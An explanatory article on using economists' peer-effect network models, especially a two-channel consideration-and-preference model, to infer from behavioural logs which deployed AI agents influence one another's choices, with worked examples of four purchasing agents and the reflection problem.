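# Inferring which deployed AI agents influence one another's choices from behavioural logs with peer-effect network models

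## What does it mean for one AI agent to influence another, and why is it hard to see in a log?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that picks and carries out actions, such as calling a search tool, ordering from a supplier, revising a plan or publishing a post. Companies and online platforms now run many such agents side by side, and the agents often face the same kinds of choice repeatedly. Peer-effect network models, which economists developed for people and firms, are statistical models that relate each group member's choices to those of other members. Applied to AI agents, such a model would use a behavioural log, a record of which agent chose what and when, to infer which agents change one another's choices.

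The most relevant result is in *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences* (Kashaev, Lazzati and Xiao, 2019; last revised June 2026), which proves that, under several assumptions, an unlimited record of choices determines the whole map of who influences whom. The record also determines whether each peer changes which options an agent considers, how the agent picks among them, or both.

### Agents that choose repeatedly

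A peer-effect model needs many choices from a small set of options, and agents already choose repeatedly from lists of options in commercial software. Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that Amazon's store for business software now lets a company give an agent a budget and allow it to buy certain products without human approval. An agent building a website might need a sign-in service, pick a vendor, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month. A company with fifty such agents would soon have a record of many vendor choices. Agents also choose repeatedly among tools. *NIOCIS* (2026), a study of how agents pick their next step, notes that an internal deployment has a finite set of tools, so the list of distinct actions stops growing even as the logs get longer.

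Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. Depending on the logging tool, a log may cover whole runs, single calls to a model or tool, or messages between agents, along with timestamps, inputs, results and sometimes the agent's stated reasoning. Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that even a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. Influence is hard to establish from a log because it concerns what an agent would have done if another agent had chosen differently, and the log records only what the agents did.

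### Three networks

Suppose three purchasing agents, A, B and C, work for one company. A can send messages to B. B and C can both read a shared page that lists everyone's current supplier. B ignores A, but C tends to switch suppliers when A does.

Three different networks connect these agents. The messaging network has one link, from A to B. The observation network has four links, because B and C each see A's choices and each other's. The influence network has one link, from A to C, although A never sent C a message. An analyst who inferred influence from message traffic would wrongly conclude that A influences B and would miss A's influence on C.

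The influence network is the target. Kashaev and colleagues define peers by behaviour: an agent's peers are all the other agents whose choices directly affect its own. "Directly" matters in that definition. If A moves C and C moves a fourth agent D, then A is a peer of D only if D also responds to A while C's choice stays fixed. An influence link runs from the peer to the agent it affects. (Kashaev and colleagues draw their arrows the other way, from the affected agent to its peer.)

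Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, make a similar separation. Their exposure graph links one agent to another whenever the second has received a message from the first. A second graph holds the influence that the exposure produces. To compute it, they multiply each exposure weight by the sender's centrality, raise the product to the power $1/\beta$, and rescale so that each reader's weights sum to one. A small $\beta$ gives nearly all the influence to the most prominent source, and a large one spreads it evenly over everyone the reader has heard from. They check how far the agents' declared beliefs stray from the formula's predictions, but they derive the influence weights from the message record and an assumption about attention, rather than inferring them from how one agent's choices change after another's.

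Messages are a doubtful stand-in for influence. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated persuasion among language-model agents and found that many shifts in belief left no trace in the text the agents wrote. The experiments used five small networks and two random seeds, so they are better evidence that such shifts occur than of how common they are. Log formats also vary between agent frameworks, and *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that they may not explicitly record who communicates with whom.

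### Agreement without influence

Agents can keep making the same choice without influencing one another, so a link drawn from matching choices may be wrong. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a trace in which several agents solved a word problem about painting rooms. A "Math Solver" counted seven remaining rooms and multiplied by seven to get 49. A "Mathematical Analyst" subtracted the 35 already spent from the total time of 84 and also got 49. Both had seen only the question. A "Programming Expert" then read the Analyst's output, wrote a program and returned 49.

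The Programming Expert looks like the influenced party, since it saw a peer's answer and gave the same one. In a second run, with a sparser network, it saw only the question. It returned 49 again. The arithmetic has one right answer and competent agents find it, whoever they listen to. (A single rerun can't rule out a small effect on the *chance* of answering 49, which is what a statistical model would estimate.)

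It is also a mistake to conclude that two agents don't influence each other because they rarely make the same choice. A purchasing agent might avoid whichever supplier its peer is using because that supplier slows down under load. The two would then almost never choose the same supplier, even though the influence between them was strong. The method of Kashaev and colleagues allows a peer's choice to make an agent either more or less likely to choose the same option.

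### Manski's three explanations

Charles Manski's *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000) sets out the standard account of why members of a group behave alike. In this account, endogenous interactions occur when a person's behaviour varies with the group's behaviour, and contextual interactions occur when it varies with fixed characteristics of the group's members. Correlated effects occur when the members behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face similar surroundings.

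In a team of AI agents, an interaction is endogenous if an agent searches the web more because its teammates are searching more. It is contextual if the agent searches more because its teammates have research-heavy assignments, regardless of how the teammates carry them out. If all the agents behave alike because they run on the same model, and that model tends to search often, their similarity is a correlated effect, which has a common cause and involves no influence between the agents.

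Endogenous effects produce feedback, but contextual and correlated effects do not. Manski's example is a school that tutors some of its pupils. If pupils' achievement depends on their classmates' achievement, the tutoring also helps the pupils who weren't tutored, and their progress in turn helps the tutored ones. An operator who corrects one faulty agent and hopes the others will follow is relying on an endogenous effect.

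### The reflection problem

Outcomes alone often cannot tell these explanations apart. Zenou (2026), in *Peer vs. Network Effects*, sets out the algebra for the simplest model, in which each individual's behaviour depends on group averages:

$$y_i = \alpha + \phi\,\bar y + \delta\,\bar x + \gamma x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is what individual $i$ does, $x_i$ is a characteristic of that individual, bars mark group averages (which include $i$), and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that averages out to zero. The endogenous effect is $\phi$ and the contextual effect is $\delta$. Averaging both sides over the group and solving for $\bar y$ gives

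$$\bar y = \frac{\alpha}{1-\phi} + \frac{\delta+\gamma}{1-\phi}\,\bar x$$

so the group's average behaviour is just a rescaled version of its average characteristic. Substituting this back leaves

$$y_i = \frac{\alpha}{1-\phi} + \frac{\gamma\phi+\delta}{1-\phi}\,\bar x + \gamma x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The data supply three numbers: the constant, the coefficient on $\bar x$ and the coefficient on $x_i$. The model has four unknowns.

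In an invented example with two agents, $y_i$ is the number of paid searches that agent $i$ makes in an hour, and $x_i$ is the number of research tasks that its operator assigns it. We ignore the noise. In the first case, each agent makes one search per task of its own, plus half the team's average number of searches ($\phi = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$). In the second, the agents ignore each other's searches, and each makes one search per task of its own, plus one for every task in the team's average workload ($\phi = 0$, $\delta = 1$).

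Suppose agent 1 has one task and agent 2 has three, for an average of two. In the world without influence, they make $1+2=3$ and $3+2=5$ searches. In the world with influence, they also make 3 and 5, because the average number of searches is 4 and each agent adds half of that to its own number of tasks. The two worlds match for every pair of workloads because both reduce to $y_i = x_i + \bar x$. They differ only when somebody intervenes. If an operator holds agent 2 at eleven searches an hour, agent 1 goes from three to five in the world with influence and stays at three in the other.

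Manski named this the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move almost simultaneously. Watching for longer does not reveal whether the image causes the person's movements, whether it reflects them, or whether both respond to something outside. Econometricians say that a quantity is identified when unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. In the example above, $\phi$ is not identified, so a longer log would leave it just as uncertain.

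The problem is harder when the analyst does not know who belongs to whose group, as is the case for anyone trying to infer a network. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that without this knowledge a researcher cannot recover the groups from data on behaviour, or even establish that social effects exist. A regression of individual behaviour on the group average has a slope of one for any grouping whose averages differ, even if agents are grouped by the first letter of their names, because a group's average is by definition the average of what its members do.

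### What a long record adds

Manski's negative result concerns a random sample of individuals, each with a single observed outcome. Kashaev and colleagues instead follow one fixed group through a long series of decisions. At each decision, they examine how the deciding agent's choice probabilities vary with the choice configuration, which is the list of every agent's current choice. For example, does C pick a supplier more often when A already has that supplier, with the other agents' choices held fixed?

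The timing of decisions provides much of the information about influence. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (Starck, 2026) considers two connected people who can each make one irreversible decision, such as adopting a technology, and whom the researcher observes only at the end. If both have adopted, the researcher can't tell who went first and might have influenced the other. The researcher can still estimate the strength of the influence from many such pairs. The share of pairs in which neither person adopted gives the baseline rate of adoption, and the share in which exactly one did gives the rate after a peer has adopted. A researcher who also observes the order of adoption in a large network can separate all three of Manski's effects, although the data requirements are strong.

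Agent logs often have timestamps, an advantage over most data on people, but the order in which agents act proves little about influence by itself. If two agents react to the same price cuts, and one checks prices hourly while the other checks daily, the slower agent will keep acting after the faster one even if neither influences the other.

Separating influence from other explanations always requires a further assumption. The usual one is an exclusion restriction, under which some variable affects one part of a process and not another. Manski gives the textbook example of a market, where an economist cannot work out both supply and demand from prices and quantities without knowing of something that shifts only one of them. Zenou explains that in a known social network, the characteristics of friends of friends can serve as this variable, because they affect a person only through the friends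 in between. An analyst who has only an agent log does not know the network. Kashaev and colleagues instead get their exclusion restrictions from the peers' own choices, since some peers affect only one part of an agent's decision.

### Why the channel matters

The two parts are consideration and preference. An agent's consideration set is the group of available options that it weighs when it decides. A supplier might fall outside the set because the search tool never returned it, or because it was far down a long list and the model didn't use it. The set always includes a default option, such as "do nothing" or "keep the current supplier".

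A consideration-only peer affects which options an agent considers but not how it picks among them. A preference-only peer affects only how the agent picks, and a two-channel peer affects both. Suppose C keeps switching to A's suppliers and the operator wants C to decide for itself. If A is a consideration-only peer, C is learning from A that certain suppliers exist, and having C weigh the whole catalogue at every decision should end the dependence. If C instead favours a supplier *because* A uses it, weighing the whole catalogue changes nothing, and the operator would have to hide A's choices from C or rewrite C's instructions.

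Manski made a related point about drug use among the young. Some may imitate their peers because wider use reduces the stigma, and others because they have watched peers enjoy the drug and drawn conclusions about it. An information campaign can influence the second group but should not affect the first. Manski's distinction differs slightly from the one between consideration and preference. An agent that already knows about a supplier and infers from A's purchase that the supplier must be good is learning something, but the two-channel model counts this as a preference effect because the supplier was already in the consideration set. In that model, "preference" covers everything that happens between forming the set and making the choice.

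Experiments on AI shopping agents show that it can be hard to identify the channel of influence from a choice alone. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product on the page by 90 percentage points in one condition, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku penalised it by about 35. GPT-4.1 Nano could have made the same purchase by ignoring everything below the first item or by weighing all the items and giving the top one a bonus.

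Research on peer effects has mostly left this question open. *Peer Effects in Networks*, a survey by Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, concludes that network structure generally solves the reflection problem when there are no correlated effects, but that the mechanism behind a peer effect is generally not identified. Kashaev and colleagues do identify the channel, but they require any agent with a peer that acts through both channels to also have at least one peer that acts through only one. Without that condition, a network in which every peer acts through both channels would produce the same data as one in which peers affect only preferences.

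### Has anyone tried this on AI agents?

The two-channel method has apparently not been applied to AI agents. Searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no such study, though they would miss unpublished work inside companies. Kashaev and colleagues applied the method to the expansion of two Chinese tea chains, Nayuki and Heytea. *Discrete Choice with Endogenous Peer Selection* (Kashaev and Lazzati, 2025) develops a related model in which an agent attends to only some of its peers at each decision, and applies it to fast-food chains.

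The closest work on AI agents estimates influence without splitting it into these two channels. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) uses regression methods from economics to measure how far agents on the social network Chirper drift towards the gendered writing style of the accounts they follow, and finds a modest effect. *CASPIAN* (2026), a system for detecting attacks that spread between agents, estimates influence "per channel" from logs, but its channels are routes such as messages and tool calls. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) describes deliberation among agents with an older model of opinion change, in which each agent repeatedly blends its initial view with those of others.

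Using the two-channel method on agent logs is therefore a proposal. The theorems apply to any agents that choose from a finite list and whose choices satisfy the assumptions, whether they are purchasing bots or tea chains. Some bots' choices will violate those assumptions. For example, an agent that keeps notes on suppliers it has considered and rejected may fall outside the current model, because Kashaev and colleagues assume that options an agent considered and rejected in the past do not affect what it considers now.

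## How does the peer-effect choice model describe a decision?

In the model of Kashaev and colleagues, a fixed group of agents repeatedly chooses from the same short menu. When an agent's turn comes, it forms a consideration set, then picks one option from it.

Their running example has four agents and three options. Recast for software, it has four purchasing agents that buy the same service for different departments of a company. At each decision, an agent can keep the current supplier (option 0), or buy from supplier 1 or supplier 2. "Current supplier" here means the firm that the whole company used before the agents arrived, so option 0 is the same firm for everyone and never changes. (If it meant whichever supplier the agent picked last time, the agent's own last choice would have to enter the model. An extension allows that.)

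| Deciding agent | Peers that affect what it considers | Peers that affect how it picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | none | none |

Most of what follows is about Agent 1. Agent 2 influences only which options Agent 1 considers, Agent 3 influences Agent 1 through both channels, and Agent 4 does not influence it.

### When an agent decides

Each agent has a random alarm clock and can change its choice only when the clock rings. Agent $a$'s clock rings $\lambda_a$ times per unit of time on average, and the chance of a ring in the next minute doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. The clocks are independent, so two of them never ring at exactly the same instant, and the other agents' choices are fixed when one agent decides. The choice configuration $\mathbf y=(y_1,y_2,y_3,y_4)$ lists the four agents' choices at that moment. If $\mathbf y=(0,2,1,0)$,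 then Agent 2 uses supplier 2, Agent 3 uses supplier 1, and Agents 1 and 4 have kept the current supplier.

The clocks come from the economist Lawrence Blume's paper on games, *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), in which each player waits for its clock to ring and then chooses the best response to what its neighbours are doing at that moment. Taking turns avoids an ambiguity in simultaneous choice. If Agents 1 and 3 each wanted to match the other and chose at the same time, they could both choose supplier 1 or both choose supplier 2, and the model would not determine which.

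The agents respond to current choices and don't plan ahead. For example, Agent 2 never picks supplier 1 in order to bring it to Agent 1's attention. Kashaev and colleagues say that allowing for such foresight would require a different interpretation of the model.

### Which suppliers the agent considers

Let $Q_a(v\mid n)$ be the probability that Agent $a$ considers supplier $v$ when $n$ of its consideration peers currently use that supplier. In the numerical version of the example, this probability is 1/4 with no such peers, 3/4 with one and 1 with two. For the default it is always 1, so the consideration set is never empty.

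Each supplier enters the set independently of the others, so when every agent is on the default, Agent 1 considers supplier 1 but not supplier 2 with probability $\tfrac14\times\tfrac34=\tfrac3{16}$.

According to the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Manski proposed this way of building the set in 1977, long before the work on peers. Each option enters with its own probability, independently of the rest, and at least one default is certain to enter. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2014), Manzini and Mariotti combined random consideration with a fixed ranking, so that an agent always takes the best option it has considered. They proved that choice frequencies determine both the ranking and the consideration probabilities, provided the same agent is seen choosing from different menus. Kashaev and colleagues keep the menu fixed and use changes in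 the peers' choices instead.

Independence keeps the model manageable. With ten suppliers besides the default, there are 1,024 possible consideration sets, but ten probabilities are enough to calculate the chance of each. Independence also prevents a peer's move to supplier 1 from bringing supplier 2 into the set with it. This is a strong restriction, and a search tool that returned either both suppliers or neither would violate it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* cautions that assumptions about how choice sets form are often made to get a unique answer rather than because the data support them.

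The probability $Q_a(v\mid n)$ depends on how many consideration peers use supplier $v$, but not on which ones or on what the others use. If Agent 2 moves from the default to supplier 2, Agent 1's chance of considering supplier 1 stays at 1/4. The method relies on this restriction to separate the channels. A peer's choice draws attention only to the supplier it chose, but picking involves comparing suppliers, so a peer's use of supplier 2 can make supplier 1 less attractive.

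$Q_a$ must also meet two smaller requirements. It must be positive even when no peer uses the supplier, because an agent might come across the supplier in some other way. And the first peer to adopt a supplier must change the probability of considering it, while the second must not change it by the same factor. In the example, the factors are 3 and 4/3. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 would fail the second requirement, because each peer would double the probability regardless of the other. An analyst could then still find the agent's peers, but could not tell which of the preference peers also affect consideration.

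### How the agent picks

Let $R_a(v\mid \mathbf m,\mathcal C)$ be the probability that Agent $a$ picks option $v$ from consideration set $\mathcal C$, where $\mathbf m$ lists how many of the agent's preference peers use each supplier in the set. This choice rule can take almost any form, including a deterministic one. In their numerical example, Kashaev and colleagues use the logit rule, a standard formula in which the probability of picking an option with score $u$ is proportional to $e^u$. The default scores 0. A supplier scores 3 if no preference peer uses it and 4.5 if one does.

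Suppose again that everyone is on the default. If Agent 1 considers only supplier 1 and the default, it picks supplier 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^3}{1+e^3}\approx 0.953$$

If it considers supplier 2 as well, the probability falls to

$$\frac{e^3}{1+2e^3}\approx 0.488$$

The choice rule depends on how many preference peers use each supplier, and again not on which ones. So two peers that act through the same channels must have equal effects. This is a strong assumption for software, since an agent might give more weight to one peer than to another.

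The model also requires that when a first preference peer adopts a supplier, the agent becomes more likely to pick that supplier from every consideration set that contains it, or less likely from every such set. Otherwise, a peer might make supplier 1 more attractive when it is the only alternative to the default and less attractive when supplier 2 is also in the set. These effects could cancel out, so that the peer's influence would not show up in the agent's overall choices. The direction of the effect can differ between agents and between suppliers.

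### The probability of a choice

A log usually doesn't record the consideration set. It can at best yield the conditional choice probability $P_a(v\mid\mathbf y)$, the probability that Agent $a$ picks $v$ when the choice configuration is $\mathbf y$. The model obtains this by adding up over every consideration set that contains $v$:

$$P_a(v\mid\mathbf y)=\sum_{\mathcal C\ni v}R_a(v\mid\mathbf m,\mathcal C)\prod_{w\in\mathcal C}Q_a(w\mid n_w)\prod_{w\notin\mathcal C}\bigl(1-Q_a(w\mid n_w)\bigr)$$

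Here $n_w$ is the number of consideration peers using option $w$. Both $n_w$ and $\mathbf m$ can be read off from the configuration by anyone who knows the network. For Agent 1 and supplier 1, with everyone on the default, the sum has two terms:

$$\tfrac14\times\tfrac34\times0.953+\tfrac14\times\tfrac14\times0.488\approx0.209$$

Both terms contain the probability 1/4 that Agent 1 considers supplier 1 at all. Taking that factor out gives the form on which the rest of the method depends:

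$$P_a(v\mid\mathbf y)=Q_a(v\mid n_v)\times D_a(v\mid\mathbf y)$$

The second factor, $D_a$, is the probability that the agent picks $v$ once it has considered $v$. In the example, $D_a=\tfrac34\times0.953+\tfrac14\times0.488\approx0.836$. The next table shows how the two factors for Agent 1 and supplier 1 change when a single agent leaves the default. The final column matches the values Kashaev and colleagues report.

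| Change from everyone on the default | Probability that Agent 1 considers supplier 1 | Probability that it then picks supplier 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.250 | 0.836 | 0.209 |
| Agent 2 moves to supplier 1 | 0.750 | 0.836 | 0.627 |
| Agent 2 moves to supplier 2 | 0.250 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| Agent 3 moves to supplier 1 | 0.750 | 0.944 | 0.708 |
| Agent 3 moves to supplier 2 | 0.250 | 0.374 | 0.093 |
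| Agent 4 moves to either supplier | 0.250 | 0.836 | 0.209 |

Agent 2's move to supplier 1 changes only the first factor, while Agent 3's move there changes both. In the third row, Agent 2's move to supplier 2 lowers the *second* factor from 0.836 to 0.604, even though Agent 2 has no effect on how Agent 1 picks from a given set. Agent 1 is now more likely to consider supplier 2, so supplier 1 more often has a rival in the set. $D_a$ combines the choice rule with the chance that each rival option is also in the set, so it is not a measure of preference.

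### Why one peer must use a single channel

The table is inconsistent with a simpler model in which Agent 1 always considers the whole menu and Agents 2 and 3 affect only how it picks. The choice rule depends only on how many peers have adopted a supplier, so under that model Agent 1 would be equally likely to choose supplier 1 whichever of the two agents had adopted it. But the probability is 0.627 when Agent 2 has adopted it and 0.708 when Agent 3 has.

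If Agent 2 also acted through both channels, the two peers would have identical effects, and Agent 1's choice probabilities would depend only on how many of them used each supplier. An analyst could then reproduce those probabilities exactly by assuming that Agent 1 considers every supplier and setting its choice rule equal to the probabilities in the log. The analyst could not detect this error with any amount of data. This is why an agent with a two-channel peer must also have a single-channel peer. Agent 1 meets this condition because Agent 2 in fact acts through only one channel. The condition doesn't apply to the other agents, because they have no two-channel peers.

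The proofs also need what Kashaev and colleagues call a regularity condition, which rules out certain coincidences. For instance, a peer's adoption of supplier 1 might triple the chance that an agent considers that supplier but reduce the chance that the agent then picks it to a third. The two effects would cancel, and the peer would seem to have no influence. The condition fails only if such a cancellation occurs at every choice configuration, which becomes less plausible as the number of peers or options grows.

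### The earlier model with one channel

The two-channel model grew out of a simpler one. Kashaev and Lazzati (2019), in *Peer Effects in Random Consideration Sets*, assumed that each person has a fixed ranking of the options and that peers affect only consideration. A person picks the default only when nothing else has come to mind. The probability of choosing $v$ is then the probability of considering it and overlooking everything better:

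$$P_a(v\mid\mathbf y)=Q_a(v\mid\mathbf y)\prod_{w\text{ better than }v}\bigl(1-Q_a(w\mid\mathbf y)\bigr)$$

In this version, when a friend switches from the default to an option that the person ranks below $v$, the person's chance of choosing $v$ does not change. Under the usual models of peer effects in preferences, the same switch would change that chance because it makes the friend's new option more attractive to the person.

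Peers can substantially affect people's choices by influencing which options they consider, even when nobody's tastes change. Kashaev and Lazzati simulated five people who repeatedly chose between two restaurants and eating at home. Two of them preferred the same restaurant and had one friend each. The one whose friend shared that preference failed to choose the restaurant 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the one whose friend preferred the other restaurant. A purchasing agent might similarly choose its best option more often when its peers' needs resemble its own.

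### What an agent may remember

The basic model leaves out an agent's own past, which is unrealistic for an agent that tends to stay with its current supplier. Kashaev and colleagues therefore let consideration and choice depend on the agent's current option and on a limited number of past choice configurations. An agent could then be certain to consider its current supplier, or more likely to consider the supplier that a peer adopted most recently. The assumptions must hold, and the analyst must estimate choice probabilities, separately for each possible history.

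The extension covers past choices, but not options that the agent considered and rejected. Suppose Agent 1 is more likely to consider supplier 2 today if it also considered supplier 2 last time. The log shows only what the agent picked last time, not what it considered. That pick depended partly on its preference peers, so their choices carry information about what the agent considered then, and therefore about what it considers now. Every peer would then seem to affect consideration, and the exclusion restrictions would no longer hold.

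### The long run

With four agents and three options, there are $3^4=81$ choice configurations. Because only one agent decides at a time, each configuration can change directly into eight others. Agent $a$ moves to a different option $v$ at rate $\lambda_a P_a(v\mid\mathbf y)$, so the next change depends only on the current configuration, which makes this a Markov process.

The assumptions give every option a positive probability at every decision. The group can therefore move between any two configurations in at most four decisions, if the agents that need to change do so one after another. A finite Markov process in which every state can be reached from every other has exactly one long-run distribution. This distribution gives the share of time the group spends in each configuration, whatever the starting point, and every share is positive. The agents keep changing suppliers, but the shares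 become stable.

Kashaev and Lazzati calculate the share of time two identical agents spend in each combination of choices when they influence each other's consideration and choose between one option and a default. With the probabilities used above (1/4 if the other agent is on the default, 3/4 if it has adopted the option), both are on the default 3/8 of the time, both have the option 3/8 of the time, and they differ the remaining quarter of the time. Each agent spends half its time on the option, so two unconnected agents that did the same would differ half the time.

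Without the positive probabilities, the outcome can depend on the starting choices and on chance. Blume studied players on a grid who always choose the best response to their four neighbours. In one case, a player adopts strategy 0 if at least one neighbour uses it. Suppose a single player starts with strategy 0 and everyone else with strategy 1. If that player's clock rings before any neighbour's, which happens with probability 1/5, the player switches to strategy 1 and strategy 0 disappears for good. Otherwise a neighbour adopts strategy 0, and on a finite grid it spreads to everyone. After either outcome nobody changes again, so a longer log would only repeat the same choices. In the model of Kashaev and colleagues, every configuration keeps recurring, so a long enough log will contain Agent 1's decisions under every combination of its peers' choices.

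## How does the method find who influences whom, and through which channel?

The method compares an agent's decisions under choice configurations that differ only in what one or two other agents were using. Kashaev and colleagues set out these comparisons in six propositions that build on one another. All six treat the conditional choice probabilities as exactly known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them from a log.

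| Proposition | What it recovers about an agent | What it needs, beyond the model's basic assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Its peers | Nothing more |
| 3.2 | Which peers are consideration-only | Two options besides the default, and two peers |
| 3.3 | Which of the other peers are two-channel and which preference-only | A single-channel peer if any peer is two-channel, and three peers in all if none is consideration-only |
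| 3.4 | The factor by which each extra peer changes the chance of considering an option | The types of all its peers |
| 3.5 | What it would choose from a shorter menu | One consideration-only peer for each option removed |
| 3.6 | All its consideration probabilities and its choice rule | Enough consideration-only peers to remove all but one supplier, and one outside fact about each supplier |

The four purchasing agents can illustrate every step. Let $P(1\mid xy)$ be the probability that Agent 1 picks supplier 1 when Agent 2 currently uses option $x$ and Agent 3 uses option $y$. Agent 4 has no effect on Agent 1, so the notation leaves it out. With the parameters that Kashaev and colleagues chose, the nine probabilities are:

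| | Agent 3 on the default | Agent 3 on supplier 1 | Agent 3 on supplier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 on the default | 0.209 | 0.708 | 0.093 |
| Agent 2 on supplier 1 | 0.627 | 0.944 | 0.280 |
| Agent 2 on supplier 2 | 0.151 | 0.641 | 0.045 |

An analyst with an unlimited log would know these numbers, but not the consideration probabilities and choice rule behind them.

### Step 1: find the peers

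Start with everyone on the default and switch one agent to supplier 1. If Agent 1's probability of picking supplier 1 changes, the agent that switched is a peer. Kashaev and colleagues measure the change in the natural logarithm of the probability:

$$\ln P(1\mid 10)-\ln P(1\mid 00)=\ln\frac{0.627}{0.209}\approx1.10$$

for Agent 2, and $\ln(0.708/0.209)\approx1.22$ for Agent 3. For Agent 4 the change is zero. Agent 1's peers are therefore Agents 2 and 3.

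The analyst uses the logs to compare how often Agent 1 picked supplier 1 while all the other agents were on the default with how often it did so while Agent 2 alone was on supplier 1. The analyst doesn't switch any agent's choice to make this comparison, so the difference is evidence of influence only if, as the model assumes, nothing else, such as prices, changed between the two sets of decisions.

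Holding the other agents' choices fixed separates direct influence from influence that travels through a third agent. In the example, Agent 3 influences Agent 1, which influences Agent 2, so a change by Agent 3 tends to alter what Agent 2 does later. But among decisions that Agent 2 made while Agent 1 held the same option, Agent 3's choice makes no difference, so the comparison correctly finds no direct link from Agent 3 to Agent 2. The four agents have twelve possible links to check, and five of them exist.

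Under the model's assumptions, every single-channel peer produces a nonzero change. A two-channel peer's effects could have opposite signs and cancel, so the proof needs the regularity condition to rule that out.

A nonzero change doesn't show which channel produced it. Agent 3's 1.22 is the sum of 1.10 from consideration and 0.12 from how Agent 1 picks, but an analyst sees only the total.

### Step 2: find the consideration-only peers

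The second step asks whether a peer's effect depends on what another peer is doing with a *different* supplier.

Agent 2's adoption of supplier 1 triples Agent 1's chance of considering that supplier and changes nothing else, so it should also triple Agent 1's chance of choosing it, whether Agent 3 is on the default or on supplier 2. The table shows this increase in both cases: the probability rises from 0.209 to 0.627 with Agent 3 on the default, and from 0.093 to 0.280 with Agent 3 on supplier 2.

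The double difference expresses this comparison as a single number. Take an agent $a$ with two peers, $b$ and $c$, and two different suppliers, $v$ and $w$. Let $P_a(v\mid b_v,c_w)$ be the probability that $a$ picks $v$ when $b$ is on $v$, $c$ is on $w$ and everyone else is on the default. The double difference for $b$ is

$$\bigl[\ln P_a(v\mid b_v,c_w)-\ln P_a(v\mid c_w)\bigr]-\bigl[\ln P_a(v\mid b_v)-\ln P_a(v\mid \mathbf 0)\bigr]$$

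where $\mathbf 0$ means that everyone is on the default. The first bracket is the effect of $b$'s adoption while $c$ uses the rival supplier, and the second is the same effect while $c$ is on the default. For Agent 2 it is $\ln3-\ln3=0$. (The rounded entries in the table give 0.004, but the exact value is zero.)

The method uses log probabilities because a consideration-only peer multiplies the choice probability by a fixed factor. Taking logs turns that factor into a fixed amount, which cancels when the log probabilities are subtracted. Without logs, Agent 2's adoption adds 42 percentage points when Agent 3 is on the default and only 19 when Agent 3 is on supplier 2, so an analyst who subtracted the raw probabilities would wrongly conclude that the effect depends on Agent 3.

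For Agent 3 the cancellation fails. Its adoption of supplier 1 multiplies Agent 1's probability by 3.39 when Agent 2 is on the default (0.209 to 0.708), and by 4.25 when Agent 2 is on supplier 2 (0.151 to 0.641). The double difference is

$$\ln\frac{0.641}{0.151}-\ln\frac{0.708}{0.209}\approx0.2256$$

so Agent 3 affects how Agent 1 picks. The reason lies in the competition between suppliers. If Agent 1 considers only supplier 1 and the default, it picks supplier 1 about 95% of the time anyway, and Agent 3's adoption can raise that only to 99%. If supplier 2 is also in the set, Agent 3's adoption raises the figure from 49% to 81%. When Agent 2 uses supplier 2, Agent 1 considers that supplier more often, and Agent 3's adoption of supplier 1 then matters more.

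The second peer must influence the agent's choices, because an agent with no influence would leave every probability unchanged. Proposition 3.2 therefore requires at least two peers. Agent 2 has only one peer, Agent 1. Step 1 finds that link, but the proof does not identify its channel.

One nonzero double difference, for any pair of suppliers and any second peer, is enough to show that a peer affects preferences, whereas a peer counts as consideration-only only if the double difference is zero in every such comparison. The two peers must start on the default in each comparison, but the same equality holds whatever the rest of the group is doing. This helps in a large group, where the agents will seldom all be on the default at once.

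### Step 3: separate two-channel from preference-only peers

Agent 3 affects how Agent 1 picks, and it may also affect what Agent 1 considers. To find out whether it does, the analyst can use Agent 2 as a probe, because Agent 2's adoption of supplier 1 changes only the chance that Agent 1 considers that supplier. This time both peers move to the *same* supplier.

If Agent 3 had no effect on consideration, then Agent 2 would always be the first consideration peer to adopt supplier 1, and its adoption would triple Agent 1's probability whatever Agent 3 was using. In fact, with Agent 3 already on supplier 1, Agent 2's adoption raises the probability only from 0.708 to 0.944, a factor of 4/3. The test statistic is

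$$\ln\frac{0.944}{0.708}-\ln\frac{0.627}{0.209}=\ln\tfrac43-\ln3\approx-0.8109$$

Agent 3 had evidently already drawn Agent 1's attention to supplier 1, so Agent 2 had less effect. Agent 3 is a two-channel peer.

Agent 3's own choices give the opposite answer. Agent 2 affects only which suppliers Agent 3 considers, and Agent 1 affects only Agent 3's preferences among them. When everyone is on the default, Agent 3 picks supplier 1 with probability 0.209, which rises to 0.627 if Agent 2 adopts supplier 1. When Agent 1 is already on supplier 1, Agent 2's adoption raises the probability from 0.236 to 0.708. Agent 2's adoption triples the probability in both cases, so Agent 1 has no effect on what Agent 3 considers.

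The test relies on the model's assumption that a second consideration peer changes the chance of consideration by a different factor from the first.

#### When no peer is consideration-only

When an agent has no consideration-only peer to serve as a probe, Kashaev and colleagues show how to construct one from two other peers. Suppose an agent with the same probabilities as Agent 1 has three peers whose types the analyst doesn't know: X and Z are two-channel, and Y is preference-only. In step 1, the analyst finds that X and Z each multiply the probability of picking supplier 1 by 3.39, and Y multiplies it by 1.13. Since the model requires peers of the same type to have equal effects, the analyst can put X and Z in one group and Y in another.

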